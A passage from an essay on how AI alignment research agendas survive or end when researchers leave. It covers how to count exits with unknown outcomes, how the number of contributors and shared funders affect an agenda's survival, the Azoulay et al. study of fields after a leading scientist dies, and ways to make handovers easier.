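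The entries in the 2024 graveyard are no easier to count. They include David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, but the same edition lists his lab at Mila, in Montreal, as active. They also include "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team, because related work continued after the team disbanded.

An unchanged name is also unreliable evidence that an agenda continued. In 2023 the survey listed Altair, Jacob Hilton and Thomas Kwa under "Understanding optimisation". A year later the entry had almost the same description but listed three different people, Alex Flint, Guillaume Corlouer and Nicolas Macé, while Altair had his own entry. A count based on labels would record this as a successful handover, even though the second group may have been working on the question all along and nothing in the survey shows that they used the first group's results.

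Similar vocabulary isn't enough to show that an agenda continued, either. In work on self-fulfilling prophecies, Hudson asked how to stop a predictor from manipulating the world to make its predictions come true. The 2025 entry on "hyperstition" is about how stories about AI in training data affect the way models behave. A solution to one problem might not help with the other.

### How to count when some outcomes are unknown

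Unknown outcomes don't make a count useless, because they still allow a lowest and a highest possible rate. Suppose there were *N* exits. Researchers know that *a* of the agendas ended, and they have no outcome for *u* of them. If every unknown agenda continued, the share that ended is *a*/*N*. If every one of them ended, it is (*a* + *u*)/*N*. The true share must lie between the two:

*a*/*N* ≤ share that ended ≤ (*a* + *u*)/*N*

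In an invented example of 10 exits, 2 agendas are known to have ended and 3 have unknown outcomes, so between 20% and 50% of the exits ended an agenda. Dropping the unknown cases gives 2 out of 7, or 29%, which is probably too low because it assumes that the three unknown agendas ended about as often as the others. An agenda that nobody can find is more likely to have ended than one with new papers.

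Each unknown case adds 10 percentage points to the range, so three emails to former researchers could narrow it more than a long statistical analysis. But the range is reliable only if the known outcomes are correct. If one of the two agendas counted as ended actually continued under a new name, the true share could be as low as 10%.

Ten exits would also be too few to estimate with much precision how often future exits will end an agenda, even if every outcome were known. If 2 of the 10 agendas had ended, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 3% to 56%. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percentage points either way would require roughly 60 to 100 exits with known outcomes.

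The five agendas in the previous section can't be used this way because they all left plenty of public material, which probably makes them easier to continue. None of them has clearly ended and the status of one is unknown, so the formula would give a range of 0% to 20%.

The resulting error could be very large. Suppose 40 of 100 exits involve well-documented agendas and 60 involve obscure ones. If 10% of the well-documented agendas and 80% of the obscure ones end, the true rate is 52% (4 + 48 out of 100). Somebody who studied only the well-documented ones would get 10%, however carefully they researched each case. A writer who looked for lost ideas would overestimate the rate instead. Adding more cases chosen in the same way wouldn't correct either error.

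### Why the number of contributors matters

An agenda with several contributors can survive the loss of one. Suppose each contributor leaves within two years with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that all *k* contributors leave is then *q*ᵏ. If *q* is 0.3, a one-person agenda has a 30% chance of losing everyone, while a three-person agenda has a 2.7% chance.

People who work on the same agenda often depend on the same funder, so they may all have to leave at once. Suppose the funder has a 20% chance of closing within the two years, and each person has a 90% chance of leaving if it closes and a 15% chance if it doesn't. Any one person's chance of leaving is still 30% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15), but the chance that all three leave rises to about 15% (0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³).

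| Contributors | All leave, if exits are independent | All leave, if they share a funder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 12% |

These figures are also invented, but they show that adding people protects an agenda much less when it has only one funder. For a group of three, finding a second funder may protect the agenda more than recruiting two more people. Kosoy's agenda had four funders listed in 2023 and still had its own entry two years later, although the quality of the work could explain both the funding and the entry.

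Colleagues may leave together because they lose their funding, because the same failed experiment discourages them all, or because one of them leaves and the others can't replace that person's work. An agenda with a founder and two assistants is nearly as fragile as a one-person agenda if the assistants can't choose the next problem without the founder.

The formula also gives only the chance that every current contributor leaves. The agenda might still continue if someone new took it up, which would count as a move. It might also end while one contributor remains, if that person does too little to keep it going. The most relevant number is how many people have both the ability and the time to carry on the work.

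### What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies

The life sciences offer some evidence on what collaborators do after losing a central figure. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined what happened to scientific fields after eminent researchers died prematurely. Early deaths are more useful to study than job changes because they are much less likely to depend on how the research is going. Scientists may change jobs when their field is running out of ideas, and its later decline could then have little to do with their departure.

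The study covered 452 academic life scientists. It defined each field by the intellectual links between publications, without relying on who had worked with whom or which papers other scientists cited together, because a field defined by a star's collaborators would almost automatically seem to shrink once the star was gone.

Azoulay and colleagues then tracked new articles in these fields. The number of articles by the star's collaborators fell steeply, as earlier research had also found, but the number by other scientists rose by 8.6% on average, according to their working paper. These additional articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited, and their authors were more likely to be new to the star's field.

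The newcomers also drew on a different body of earlier research, so they were not simply continuing the star's work. Azoulay and colleagues found that intellectual, social and resource barriers had kept outsiders away, and that outsiders entered only fields less hostile to unfamiliar ideas. They concluded that star scientists tend to keep their position "a bit too long".

A similar revival is unlikely when an independent alignment researcher leaves. A star in the life sciences can influence which ideas get money and attention, so their death may make room for competitors. A researcher on a six-month grant rarely keeps anyone out. If nobody else was working on Hudson's question while he was, his departure wouldn't make it easier for others to start.

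The fields also differ greatly in size. An 8.6% rise is meaningful where outsiders already publish regularly, but if they publish nothing on an agenda, an 8.6% rise is still nothing. The fall among collaborators is probably more relevant, because it suggests that even people who knew the work well struggled to continue it or preferred to do something else. But a famous biologist's collaborators may have lost a laboratory and a powerful supporter as well as a colleague, and few independent researchers could provide a laboratory or that kind of support.

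A researcher who changes jobs can still answer questions, correct a draft or come back, so an agenda is easier to continue than after a death. But people often choose to leave, and if they leave because their research has stopped producing results, the agenda might have ended even if they had stayed. A simple comparison of agendas with and without exits would wrongly count some of those endings as caused by the exit.

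The study also measured how well whole fields did, not what happened to particular agendas. A field may flourish after a death because newcomers replace the old questions with better ones. In that case, the agenda might have changed or ended under the definitions used here, even though science as a whole was better off.

### What makes it easier for someone else to continue

Written results help a successor most when they explain what failed as well as what worked. A finished paper may leave out approaches that took months to rule out, and a postmortem like the one from the sharp left turn project can save somebody from repeating them. For a conceptual agenda, it also helps to know which definitions the founder had come to doubt.

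Empirical agendas depend more on code and data. Suppose an experiment took four months, including three to build the software. A successor who gets working code and clear instructions can repeat it in about a month and then try something new. If the code runs only on the founder's computer, the successor may have to start again. Even good files are useful only if somebody wants to use them, and Moehn's careful plan for his experiments led to no known follow-up.

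Co-authors already know much of what a newcomer would need months to learn. But the fall in articles by collaborators in the life sciences shows that co-authors won't necessarily take over the agenda. A co-author may have contributed only one proof or one set of experiments, and may have an agenda of their own. It is worth asking them, before the founder leaves, whether they would work on the next problem if they had the money.

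It is probably safest for a successor to start while the founder is still working. Duleba is learning Wentworth's theory this way, which lets Wentworth find out whether she can extend it, though neither has announced plans to leave. This overlap is much harder to arrange after a grant has ended, when the founder may need to find other work quickly.

Moving a whole group can preserve even more. When Ought's work passed to Elicit, Gavin noted that most of the former staff were working at the new organisation. They could keep using what they had learned together without explaining it all to strangers. An independent researcher has no staff, but could try to bring one or two collaborators to a new employer, or arrange before accepting a job to keep a few hours a month for questions about the earlier work.

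Grantmakers could test whether preparing for a researcher's exit makes the agenda more likely to continue. They could offer an extra month's pay to a randomly chosen half of the researchers who are about to stop, on condition that they tidy their code, write up their failures and talk to possible successors. Two years later, someone who didn't know which researchers had received the money could check how many agendas in each half had continued. At the LTFF's typical stipend in 2024, the extra month would cost a little over $8,000 per person.
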